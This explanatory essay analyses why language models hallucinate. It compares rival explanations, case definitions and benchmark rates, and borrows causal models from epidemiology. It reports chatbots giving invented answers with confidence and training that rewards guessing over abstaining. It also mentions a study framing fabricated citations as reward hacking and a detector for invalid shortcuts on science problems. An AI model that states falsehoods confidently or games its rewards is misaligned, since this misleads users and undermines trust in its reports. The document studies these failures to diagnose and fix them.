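# The Several Causes of Hallucination in Language Models: How to Weigh Them and Choose What to Fix

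## Hallucination, how language models are built, and the rival explanations

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are chatbots that run on such models. All three sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they give a plausible false statement without signalling doubt (researchers also use wider and narrower definitions). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). On 11 November 2025 they asked the three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, although the initials of that name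 are not PGGB. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

All three answers were wrong. None of the chatbots replied that it did not know or asked where the user had seen the letters. A diagram in the paper includes two other possible outputs, "Production Guild of Great Britain" and "I don't know".

A mistake about an acronym is unlikely to harm anyone, but *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of research on the subject, points out that the same failure in medicine could lead to a wrong diagnosis or an unsuitable treatment. Researchers broadly agree that the problem is serious but disagree about its causes. Their disagreement is easier to follow with some idea of how developers make a chatbot, because a cause can arise at almost any step.

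### How developers build and run a language model

To build a language model, developers first collect web pages, books and articles in bulk and filter out duplicates and junk. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, puts the training sets of small open models at roughly 2 to 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). All of Wikipedia comes to about 6 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the smallest of these sets, so most of the text has to come from less careful sources, which contain falsehoods. If many pages credit Thomas Edison alone with the light bulb, a model trained on them will tend to do the same. Text can also be out of date, contradict other text, or mention a fact so rarely that the model never learns it, as may have happened with PGGB.

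Developers also choose an architecture, the layout of the network that will learn from the text. Nearly all current models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to set how much each earlier token affects the next one. Alansari and Luqman report that over long inputs, attention can spread thinly across tokens that have little to do with the question. Models also process text as tokens instead of letters, which, according to Kalai and colleagues, makes them poorly suited to counting the letters in a word.

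Then comes pretraining. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a stretch of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single predictions:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Pretraining raises that product for the passages in the training set, and the formula has no term for truth. The resulting base model works rather like autocomplete. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it may well supply a date even if the real one never occurred in its training text, because a date normally follows such words. One wrong token can also lead to others, because each prediction builds on genuine text during pretraining but on the model's own earlier output in use.

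A base model continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers make it a better one through post-training, which covers all the training after pretraining. They usually begin by fine-tuning the model on example prompts paired with good responses. If the examples always give a firm answer, even to questions the base model cannot answer, the model may learn to answer firmly when it doesn't know. In preference training, people judge the model's responses, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments. They then adjust the first model so that its responses score well with the second. Raters who like confident or agreeable responses pass that preference on to the model. Adjusting a model by trial and reward in this way is a form of reinforcement learning. Developers also use reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, for instance on mathematics or programming problems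 where software can check the result. In that training, the reward an abstention ("I don't know") receives, if any, may matter a great deal.

Throughout development, developers test candidate versions on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule, and keep the versions that do well. Testing doesn't change the model itself, but it helps determine which version the public gets. It can go wrong in two different ways. Alansari and Luqman worry that common automatic metrics miss factual errors, so hallucinations go undetected. Kalai and colleagues worry that most popular benchmarks score declining to answer the same as a wrong answer, which favours versions that guess.

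The remaining steps happen each time someone uses the model. The model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token, and a decoding procedure turns them into text. The procedure can choose the most likely token each time, or it can draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, usually after excluding the least likely ones. Random draws produce livelier prose, but occasionally also a false word that choosing the most likely token would have avoided.

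The prompt also contributes to hallucination. The experiments in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) included deliberately misleading prompts, such as a request for more about the Swiss capital, "which I think is Geneva". Many chatbots also retrieve documents from the web or a private collection and add them to the prompt. Retrieval can supply a missing fact or introduce a new error. Brunello describes a passage that gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 ft) and a response that gives it as 1,083 metres.

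### Six explanations and the fixes they suggest

Most accounts of hallucination put the weight on one or two of these steps. The main ones, with the remedy that follows most naturally from each, are these:

| Explanation | Claim | Fix it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The training text lacks the fact, or mentions it too rarely for the model to learn it | Add training data, or retrieve the fact when a user asks |
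| Grading | Benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers end up favouring models that guess | Change how the main benchmarks score errors and abstentions |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning and preference training teach a model to sound sure beyond what it has learned | Change the examples, the instructions to raters or the rewards |
| Decoding | Random choice among tokens lets false ones through | Make the choice less random |
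| Weak self-knowledge | The model cannot tell reliably which questions it is able to answer | Improve its estimates of confidence, and have it abstain when confidence is low |
| Architecture | The design of the network itself produces errors | Redesign the network, or alter the parts at fault |

The explanations in the table overlap. Kalai and colleagues combine two stages, arguing that pretraining creates a pressure towards false statements and that grading then keeps later training from removing them. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* covers the self-knowledge explanation, that models keep answering beyond what they know, but links this to training objectives that reward fluent answers. Weak self-knowledge may therefore be partly a product of training. Evidence for the architecture explanation includes an experiment in *Look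 Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate* (2024), which reduced hallucinations by switching off particular attention layers near the beginning or end of a network. But pretraining had shaped those layers, so the result does not cleanly separate the effect of the design from the effect of what the network learned.

Researchers also disagree about whether any fix can succeed completely. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination is unavoidable and that this limits every current remedy. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers of the research by Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain. It also argues that better accuracy will not end the problem, because some questions are impossible for anyone to answer.

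The explanation a developer accepts determines where it spends money and effort. A company that blames missing knowledge will buy data and build search tools, while one that blames post-training will rewrite its examples and retrain its raters. Decoding settings are cheap to change, but a new architecture means pretraining from scratch, which is about the most expensive thing a developer can do. No single company can change all the grading, because outside researchers write many of the benchmarks and run the leaderboards. To fix the PGGB answers, for example, a developer could add a glossary of abbreviations to the training text, or reward "I don't know" when the abbreviation is obscure. The glossary would help with PGGB but do little for the next obscure question. The reward might help with both, but the chatbot might then also say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

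Picking the wrong stage to fix can waste money and make other failures worse. In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 9,448 test items that separates four kinds of failure: missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, faulty reasoning and disregard of instructions. They tested 24 models and then compared three common remedies: worked examples in the prompt, training to follow instructions, and extra training on reasoning. None consistently improved results across all four kinds of failure, and gains on one often came with losses on another. They argue that a model is much harder to fix without knowing where the process failed. However, the benchmark counts every lost point as hallucination, even when the model only exceeded a word limit, so some of these trade-offs may have little to do with false statements.

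### What surveys of causes leave out

The large surveys of the field mostly list the causes of hallucination rather than rank them. Alansari and Luqman go through six stages, from data collection to inference (running the finished model), and name about twenty causes, among them biased data, overfitting and ambiguous prompts. Their discussion of causes does not estimate the share of hallucinations that any one of them accounts for. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, likewise trace false statements to sources at several stages, from pretraining through fine-tuning and preference training to use.

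The surveys' lists of causes also don't match. Alansari and Luqman discuss the snowballing of early mistakes under pretraining, because the mismatch between genuine text and the model's own output originates there. Brunello discusses it under inference, where the damage occurs. Alansari and Luqman use the term "exposure bias" for this mismatch, while Brunello uses it for a tendency to reproduce whatever was most common in the training text, such as gender stereotypes. Weighing causes by counting how many surveys mention them would therefore mean adding up different things.

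Several researchers have noticed the gap. Li and colleagues complain that earlier surveys stop at description. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, attribute the difficulty of diagnosis to "the complex interplay of underlying causes". Anh-Hoang and colleagues try to measure the causes. They calculate how much a model's hallucination rate changes with the wording of the prompt, and how much the rate varies between models given the same wording. A third score is meant to capture the combined effect of prompt and model. These scores attach numbers to causes, but "the model" is a single category covering data, training and architecture, so a developer who learns that the model is at fault still does not know which stage to work on.

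Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have long faced this kind of problem. They have models for outcomes that need several conditions at once, and methods for estimating what share of cases would not have occurred without a given cause. A limited search of preprint servers, the medical database PubMed and the wider web found no study that applied either to hallucination. Some recent work connects epidemiology with AI but addresses other questions. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the use of AI as an exposure that may affect people's health, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adapts disease surveillance to reports of harm from AI.

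Researchers have applied causal methods from statistics to hallucination, but usually to one cause at a time. For example, *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) describes an experiment that changes the social bias in a passage, keeps its topic and sentence structure fixed, and compares the hallucination rates. *HART* (2026) examines individual errors, matching each false passage with a probable mechanism and with outside evidence, which is closer to a case report than to a population study.

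An older paper, *Quantifying and Attributing the Hallucination of Large Language Models via Association Analysis* (2023), comes closest to an epidemiological analysis. In it, Du, Wang and colleagues used the terms "risk factors" and "confounders" (other differences that distort a comparison). They reasoned that a hallucination rate alone can mislead. If one model does badly on rare facts and another on logic puzzles, the mix of questions in the test determines which looks worse. So they fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once, to the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

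Hallucination was more common on rare facts, at least for the newer models. Asked to explain 200 terms from the rarest 30% in Wikipedia text, GPT-4 hallucinated on 19.5%, and the rate fell as terms became more frequent. That relationship was statistically significant at the 5% level for only two of the five models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. On logic puzzles, the hallucination rate depended on the number of rules and facts. Du and colleagues calculate that each extra rule multiplied GPT-4's hallucination rate by 1.22, but this figure comes from a logistic regression, so it applies to the odds of hallucination rather than the rate. The two ratios are close only when the outcome is rare, and GPT-4 failed on 43% of the puzzles. Starting from 43%, multiplying the odds by 1.22 brings the rate to about 48%, only a 1.1-fold rise.

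The study shows that the approach is workable, but it does not test most of the rival explanations because nearly all its risk factors are properties of the question, such as how rare a term is or how many rules a puzzle contains. It does not include grading as a factor, it used only default decoding settings, and its five models differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of post-training. Each task also had its own regression, with no term for two factors acting together, so the results cannot show whether rare facts increase hallucination more in models whose training rewarded guessing.

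## Defining and counting hallucinations

Du and colleagues had to decide which answers to count as hallucinations before they could relate hallucination to the rarity of a term. Epidemiologists call such a rule a case definition. They fix it before looking for causes, because changing it can raise the number of reported cases even when the disease has not become more common. In 1993 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention widened its definition of AIDS to include people with very low counts of one type of immune cell, and reported cases more than doubled that year, mostly because of the new definition. If a model's hallucination rate doubles between two versions, its developer likewise has to rule out a change in definition before blaming the training data.

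### Four case definitions

The widest definition counts any factual error, even in an answer marked as a guess. It is simple to apply when a question has a known answer, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes it as the traditional view. The paper proposes counting only confident errors, meaning "incorrect information delivered without appropriate qualification". This definition is better for comparing the rival explanations, because several of them are meant to explain why a model sounds sure when it shouldn't. But it is harder to apply, because someone has to decide whether "probably" or "I believe" is enough of a warning, and two judges may disagree.

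When a model works from a document, for instance to summarise it, researchers often count claims that the document does not support. Some use a narrower test and count only claims that contradict the document, which Yona and colleagues call intrinsic hallucinations. If a summary adds a true fact that the document neither supports nor contradicts, only the first test counts it.

The choice matters a great deal in NashNova Research's *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of 230 real requests for financial analysis. The models work as agents, using tools such as search before they write. An automatic auditor checks each claim in the finished analysis against the trace, the record of what the tools returned. If that evidence is thin or conflicting, the auditor looks for outside evidence on whether the claim is true. A claim counts as a hallucination only if it has no support in the trace and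 the evidence refutes it. If lack of support were enough, between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims would be false alarms, because they turned out to be true. A false figure that an agent copies from a faulty tool does not count as a hallucination, since the error began in the tool, but it can still lower the agent's quality score.

The last definition counts claims that the training data does not support. It appeals to people who study what a model has learned, because it separates claims the model made up from errors it learned from that data. But companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom apply the definition to commercial models. It also rules out one possible cause of hallucination in advance, because a false claim repeated from the training data does not count as a hallucination.

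Applied to a few answers, most of them based on examples from the previous section, the four definitions give these results:

| Answer | Any factual error | Confident error | Unsupported by the given source | Unsupported by the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented meaning for PGGB, stated flatly | Yes | Yes | No source given | Probably |
| The same meaning, offered as a guess | Yes | No | No source given | Probably |
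| "Edison alone invented the light bulb", as many web pages have it | Yes | Yes | No source given | No |
| The Eiffel Tower is 1,083 metres tall, after a passage that gives 330 metres | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A lucky guess at a birthday the training text never mentioned | No | No | No source given | Yes |
| A true fact, learned in training, that a summary adds to its source | No | No | Yes | No |

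Only the Eiffel Tower answer is likely to count under all four.

Investigators must also choose whether to count claims or responses. If an analysis contains 50 claims and one is a hallucination, the rate is 2% of claims but 100% of responses. *AgenticFinBench* reports both. Both figures are valid, but the difference between one company's claim rate and another's response rate mostly reflects the length of the responses.

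### Error share and guess rate

Two investigators who agree on every case can still report very different rates, because they divide by different things. The error share is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions asked. The guess rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not answer correctly, which normally means the wrong answers plus the abstentions. Take two invented models, each given the same 1,000 questions:

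| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 400 |
| Wrong | 180 | 180 |
| Abstained | 120 | 420 |
| Error share | 180 / 1,000 = 18% | 180 / 1,000 = 18% |
| Guess rate | 180 / 300 = 60% | 180 / 600 = 30% |

By error share the models are equally prone to hallucinate, and by guess rate X is twice as bad. A simple formula connects the two measures:

error share = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate

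Accuracy here is the share of all questions answered correctly. The formula gives 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 for X and 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 for Y. X has the correct answer to more questions than Y, but when it lacks the answer it usually responds anyway, whereas Y usually abstains.

A developer who looks only at the error share sees 180 wrong answers, and the obvious remedy is to teach the model the right ones. This is sensible for Y, whose error share would fall to 9% if its accuracy rose to 70% and its guess rate stayed at 30%. The guess rate leaves out everything the model got right, so a developer who looks at it is more likely to notice how readily the model answers the rest. X could also reach an error share of 9% by halving its guess rate, without learning any new facts, provided it didn't start withholding correct answers as well. A developer could therefore diagnose missing knowledge or overconfidence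 from the same 180 errors, depending on which rate they looked at.

Neither rate identifies a cause by itself, and the guess rate can even get worse as a model improves. Suppose X learns the answers to 60 of the 120 questions it used to abstain on. It now gets 760 right and still gets 180 wrong, so its error share stays at 18%, but its guess rate rises from 60% to 75%. A model can also score zero on both measures by never answering, which is why Yona and colleagues recommend tracking accuracy together with attempted accuracy, the share of attempted answers that are right. Before that improvement, X's attempted accuracy is 80% and Y's is 69%, so an answer from X is more likely to be right even though X has the worse guess rate.

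### AA-Omniscience and the figures for late 2026

AA-Omniscience is the most prominent benchmark that reports a guess rate. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) to test whether models recall facts and whether they abstain when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes it. The first version had 6,000 questions. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm dropped questions that had become too easy, removed 600 that it had previously published, added new ones and fixed some that were ambiguous or contained errors. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable, and most models score lower on 1.1 because the easy questions are gone.

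Each model answers every question once, without tools, so it cannot look anything up. Another language model compares the response with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the "hallucination rate" as incorrect answers divided by incorrect, partial and unattempted answers together. This is the guess rate, except that partial answers count only in the denominator. There is no separate grade for a wrong answer given with a warning, so the benchmark comes closer to counting all factual errors than to counting only confident ones.

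The main score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so it ranges from −100 to 100. Abstentions count as zero. X would score 52 and Y would score 22.

The results below are for version 1.1 and come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the benchmark's own leaderboard, as they appeared between 28 October and 1 November 2026. Brackets show the reasoning effort setting. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

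| Model (setting) | Accuracy | Guess rate | Error share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 70% | about 22% | 46 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (max) also had a guess rate of 50%.

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score but behave very differently. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the leaderboard, but when it didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Argon's accuracy was 20 points lower, but it almost never gave a wrong answer. The two may be equally good for a quiz, but a hospital might well prefer Argon, and someone brainstorming with a search engine open might prefer Fable 5.1.

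Companies can also change places within a year. When the first version came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) said that Anthropic, which makes Claude, led because its models had low guess rates, and that OpenAI and xAI ranked high mainly because their models were accurate. Even the best models then scored only slightly above zero. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic's models led on accuracy and Google's had the lowest guess rates. Guess rates range from 4% to about 70%, which would be hard to explain by something all these models share, such as the transformer architecture.

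Published hallucination rates for Gemini 4 Carbon differ. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives 4.2% for AA-Omniscience v1.1, citing an update on 7 November. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) has a headline that calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate. Artificial Analysis gives Carbon 11%, the second lowest rate after Argon's 4%, and that is the figure to use. The gap between 4.2% and 11% is too big to be due to chance, because Carbon failed to give the right answer on about 1,260 questions, and with that many, random variation would move a rate of 11% by less than two percentage points either way.

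The 4.2% figure most likely comes from a mix-up with Argon. Voss describes it as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, and Argon answers 48% correctly. Carbon's error share doesn't explain the figure, because it is about 4.6%, and the difference is too large to come from rounding in the published figures.

Confusion over denominators does seem to affect another figure in the article. Voss writes that xAI's Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions in a test based on AA-Omniscience data. That matches the 22% guess rate that Artificial Analysis reported for a version of Grok 4.20 on the original benchmark. The share of all questions that Grok got wrong must have been lower, because it got some right.

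### Errors in the count

All these figures depend on an automatic judge, the language model GPT-5.6 Luna. Version 1.1 of the benchmark launched with results for 86 models at 3,000 answers each, a total of 258,000 answers, which would be expensive for people to grade. Artificial Analysis does not give an error rate for the judge in its description of the benchmark, but the effect of a small one is easy to calculate.

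Suppose the judge marked 2% of correct answers as incorrect. Model X's guess rate would rise from 60% to 62%, which hardly matters. Argon's would rise from 4% to nearly 6%, so almost a third of its recorded hallucinations would be the judge's mistakes. Screening for rare diseases has the same problem, because the fewer real cases there are, the larger the share of positive results that are false alarms. So as models improve, the same judge measures their hallucination rate less reliably.

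The answer key can be wrong too. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, a language-model agent wrote the original version's questions from academic and industry sources, and version 1.1 repaired some that were faulty. When the reference answer is false, a model that gives the true answer is marked as hallucinating.

Results also vary from one run to the next. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and then changed it. A spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. A few points is most of a 4.2% rate. Readers also can't sensibly compare that rate with the 50% that Artificial Analysis found for the same model unless they know what denominator OpenAI used.

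Citations are especially hard to check because the checker has to establish that a cited work does not exist. A court opinion or an obscure paper may be real and still be missing from the database being searched. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), a study of how training and prompts affect invented references, database checks alone agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample. Fabrication is also hard to define, because a reference with the wrong year may be a slip, or its details may happen to fit a different paper. Naboulsi counts such a reference as an ordinary error if it still points to the intended work and as a fabrication if it identifies another one.

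The study's main judge was a language model that searched the web, and its searches got worse while Naboulsi was collecting data. It then failed to confirm some real works, so the fabrication rates from that period are upper limits. Naboulsi contrasts this with a detector for a different fault, invalid shortcuts in science problems, which missed 39% of the cases that experts had confirmed. Rates from that detector are lower limits. Knowing the direction of the error is often more useful than knowing the judge's overall accuracy, because readers then know whether to adjust the figure up or down. One person made all the human labels, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed.

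When an investigator compares groups to find causes, it matters most whether the judge errs equally often in each group. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of real citations from every model, every measured fabrication rate will be too high, and a difference between two models will usually look smaller than it is. But if it wrongly rejects 5% of real citations from base models and 20% from post-trained models, perhaps because post-trained models cite more obscure work, post-training will appear to cause fabrication even if it has no effect. Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification. Naboulsi planned to test for it by checking whether the decline in the judge's searches had affected some experimental conditions more than others.

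## How several conditions combine to produce a false answer

People usually name one cause for a false answer, even when several conditions combined to produce it. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) illustrate this habit with a light switch. Flicking the switch turns on the light only if there is also a power supply, good wiring and a working bulb. People single out the switch because it is usually the last part to change. Similarly, someone who sees a chatbot invent a meaning for PGGB may blame the prompt, although gaps in training text collected months earlier may have mattered just as much.

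### Rothman's model

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published an influential model of outcomes that need several conditions. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together inevitably produce a disease, but would not produce it if any one of them were missing. Each condition in the set is a component cause. A necessary cause is a component that appears in every sufficient cause of the disease. Epidemiologists often draw each sufficient cause as a pie, with the components as slices.

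Krieger (1994), in *Epidemiology and the Web of Causation*, reprints Rothman's original diagram. It shows an imaginary disease with three sufficient causes, each made of five components:

| Sufficient cause | Components |
|---|---|
| I | A, B, C, D, E |
| II | A, B, F, G, H |
| III | A, C, F, I, J |

A is necessary, so removing it prevents every case. Removing B prevents the cases that arise through I or II, and removing D prevents only those that arise through I. This works even when the other components are unknown, so doctors can prevent a disease they only partly understand. However, a person in whom two sets are complete at once can still fall ill after one component is removed. If I and III are both complete, removing B leaves I incomplete, but the person still falls ill through III.

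The causes of a single event can act years apart. Rothman and Greenland describe a head injury that permanently damages someone's balance. Much later, the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice both caused the fracture. The causes of a language model's error can also be separated in time, because a fact missing from the training text may cause no error until someone asks about it.

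The model applies beyond disease to any outcome that either happens or doesn't, including a false answer. *The causal pie model* applies it to ecology and evolutionary biology.

### Why the same cause can look strong or weak

Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder in which the body cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a substance found in most protein-rich food. It can cause severe intellectual disability. Pearce and Vandenbroucke explain in *Educational note* (2019) that the disability requires both the genes and a diet high in phenylalanine. Almost everyone eats such a diet and very few people have the genes, so the genes almost entirely determine who becomes ill. People therefore regard the disease as genetic, even though doctors prevent the disability by changing the diet.

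Suppose one person in 10,000 has the genes for phenylketonuria and everyone eats normally. Having the genes then raises a person's risk from zero to near certainty, while the normal diet raises the average person's risk from zero to only 1 in 10,000. If half the people with the genes and half of those without them switched to a low-phenylalanine diet, the genes would raise the risk only to about 50%. If everyone had the genes, diet alone would determine who became ill, and the disease would look like a kind of food poisoning, even though the biology is the same in all these cases.

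Rothman and Greenland give an example from farming. Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow shanks in only one and thinks the cause is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, thinks the cause is diet.

Studies of language models can disagree for the same reason. Not knowing a fact leads to many errors in Claude Fable 5.1 but few in Gemini 4 Argon, as their guess rates show. A researcher who tested only Fable 5.1 could conclude that missing knowledge is a strong cause of hallucination, while one who tested only Argon could conclude that it is a weak one, and each would be right about the model they tested.

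The choice of questions also affects how harmful readiness to answer appears. On a test so easy that the models know every answer, it would seem harmless, because a model that always answers would have the same error share as one that abstains when unsure.

### Causes depend on the comparison

The philosopher J. L. Mackie had described much the same structure before Rothman did. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagines experts who trace a house fire to a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. Nor was it sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. It was a needed part of a set of conditions that was enough to start a fire, although other sets would have been enough too. Mackie calls this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary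 part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. A fire breaks out if and only if this expression is true:

(A and X) or Y

A is the short circuit, X is the other conditions in its set, and Y stands for all the other sets of conditions that would start a fire. Neither A nor X is enough alone. Investigators can have good evidence that A belongs in the expression without being able to specify X and Y, and people who study hallucination are in roughly the same position. X can also include absences, such as the lack of a sprinkler in a house or of a search tool in a chatbot.

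Mackie also argues that a causal claim is relative to a range of cases, which he calls the causal field. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" may mean "Why does he have it now, when he didn't before?", and the answer may be exposure to radiation. It may also mean "Why does he have it, when other men exposed to the same radiation don't?" Exposure to radiation cannot be the answer to that question, because all the men were exposed.

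ChatGPT invented a meaning for the abbreviation PGGB, and there are several ways to explain why. Someone who compares PGGB with abbreviations that ChatGPT explains correctly will probably find that it had not learned this one. Someone who compares ChatGPT with a model that abstains will find that ChatGPT is readier to answer. Someone who compares it with the same chatbot plus a good search tool will find that it lacked retrieval. All of these can be causes of the same error, so some of the dispute between rival explanations may come from people making different comparisons.

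In 1985, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose drew attention to causes that a whole population shares. Marmot (2001), in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, gives the example of a population in which everyone has smoked the same amount. A study of that population alone would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer, because smoking could not explain why one person had the disease and another did not. Investigators would have to compare the population with one that smoked less.

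Every leading developer may be selecting its models with benchmarks whose grading favours guessing. If so, comparing those models will not show what effect the benchmarks have. Similarly, the transformer architecture, which nearly all current models share, cannot explain why their guess rates differ, but it could still be part of every combination of conditions that produces a false answer. To find out whether a shared condition contributes, researchers have to change it in some models and leave it alone in others.

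Even a cause that varies from case to case can predict individual cases poorly. Marmot reports that in a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in deaths from lung cancer, because most smokers do not die of it. Yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers. Similarly, missing knowledge could still cause a large share of hallucinations even if the rarity of a fact in the training text poorly predicted which answers are false.

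### Three sufficient causes of hallucination

The rival explanations fit together as components of at least three sufficient causes:

| Sufficient cause | Components | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Unlearned fact | The model has not learned the fact; it is ready to answer when unsure; it has no working retrieval | An invented meaning for PGGB |
| (b) Common falsehood | The falsehood is common in the training text; nothing corrects it later | Edison as the sole inventor of the light bulb |
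| (c) Failed recall or calculation | The model has learned the fact or the method but does not recall or compute the answer; nothing checks the result | A wrong count of the letters in a word that the model can spell |

These sets of conditions are rough hypotheses, and researchers have mostly tested the conditions one at a time. The list of sets is also incomplete, since an answer that garbles a retrieved passage or accepts a false claim in the prompt may result from a different set.

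Set (a) is not strictly sufficient, because a guess can be right. A model that guesses someone's birthday at random will be right about once in 365 attempts, and on a true-or-false question it will be right about half the time. The set also needs a random draw that picks a wrong answer. Rothman's model is awkward on this point in medicine. If a complete set always produces the disease, then two smokers who seem alike, only one of whom gets cancer, must differ in some component that nobody has found. With language models, investigators can partly observe the hidden component. Decoding takes its random draws from a number generator, and repeating a run with the same draws normally gives the same text. Investigators can therefore hold chance fixed while they change something else.

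The table also suggests that one fix will not work equally well on every kind of error. Training a model to abstain when unsure should prevent errors about facts it hasn't learned. It should do much less about common falsehoods, because a model that was trained on a false claim thousands of times may give it a high probability and so not abstain. Good retrieval should also prevent errors about unlearned facts, so if either fix worked perfectly, the other would have none of those errors left to prevent. Neither is likely to help much when a model confidently miscounts letters, but a short program that does the counting would.

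No component in the table appears in all three sets. If the table is right, a single change could prevent all three kinds of error only if it altered something that current models share, such as pretraining on text prediction, or stopped the model from answering.

### Causes and truths by definition

A hallucination is by definition a false statement that a model gives without any sign of doubt. Answering is part of that definition, so no experiment could find a hallucination without an answer. It is easy to mistake answering for a necessary cause, because a model that never answers never errs and because, as *Health and Disease Are Dynamic Complex-Adaptive States* points out, a necessary cause typically forms part of the definition of its outcome.

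Mackie suggests that naming a cause is informative if the cause and its effect can be specified independently. The yellow fever virus is necessary for yellow fever, but calling it the cause is still informative because doctors can specify the virus without referring to the disease. Each component in the table must likewise be specifiable without referring to the false answer it helps produce.

A condition can help explain a false answer only if it is defined independently of that answer. Researchers can measure readiness to answer as a tendency by asking a model about people and places that don't exist, recording how often it answers anyway, and testing whether that rate predicts its errors on other questions. The guess rate on those other questions wouldn't explain the errors, because it would count the same hallucinations. "No working retrieval" is a cause if it means that the system had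 no search tool or that its search found no page with the answer, but the phrase explains nothing if "working" just means "would have prevented the error". Corrections and checks need equally careful definitions.

Failed recall is the hardest condition to separate from the error itself. If the wrong answer is the only evidence of it, calling the error a failure of recall only redescribes the error. Researchers need separate evidence that the model had learned the fact, such as a correct answer when they word the question differently.

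### What evidence would support each candidate

In *The environment and disease* (1965), the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal. He did not intend them as a checklist. For preventive medicine, he considered the decisive question to be whether changing the suspected cause will change how often the outcome occurs. Researchers still use the viewpoints. For example, *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* (2026) goes through all nine.

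Rothman and Greenland have reservations about nearly all of Hill's criteria for judging causation. The strength of an association is a poor guide to whether it is causal. Smoking causes heart disease, but the association is fairly weak, partly because heart disease is common anyway. Down syndrome is strongly associated with birth order, but only because later children tend to have older mothers. Consistency means finding the same association in different settings. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes Hill as giving more weight to "similar results reached in quite different ways" than to repeats of one kind of study. But a real cause will have no effect where the other conditions it needs are missing. Specificity, the idea that a cause has a single effect, fails as a general rule because some causes, such as smoking, have many effects. It can still help when a hypothesis predicts a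 change in one outcome and no change in another.

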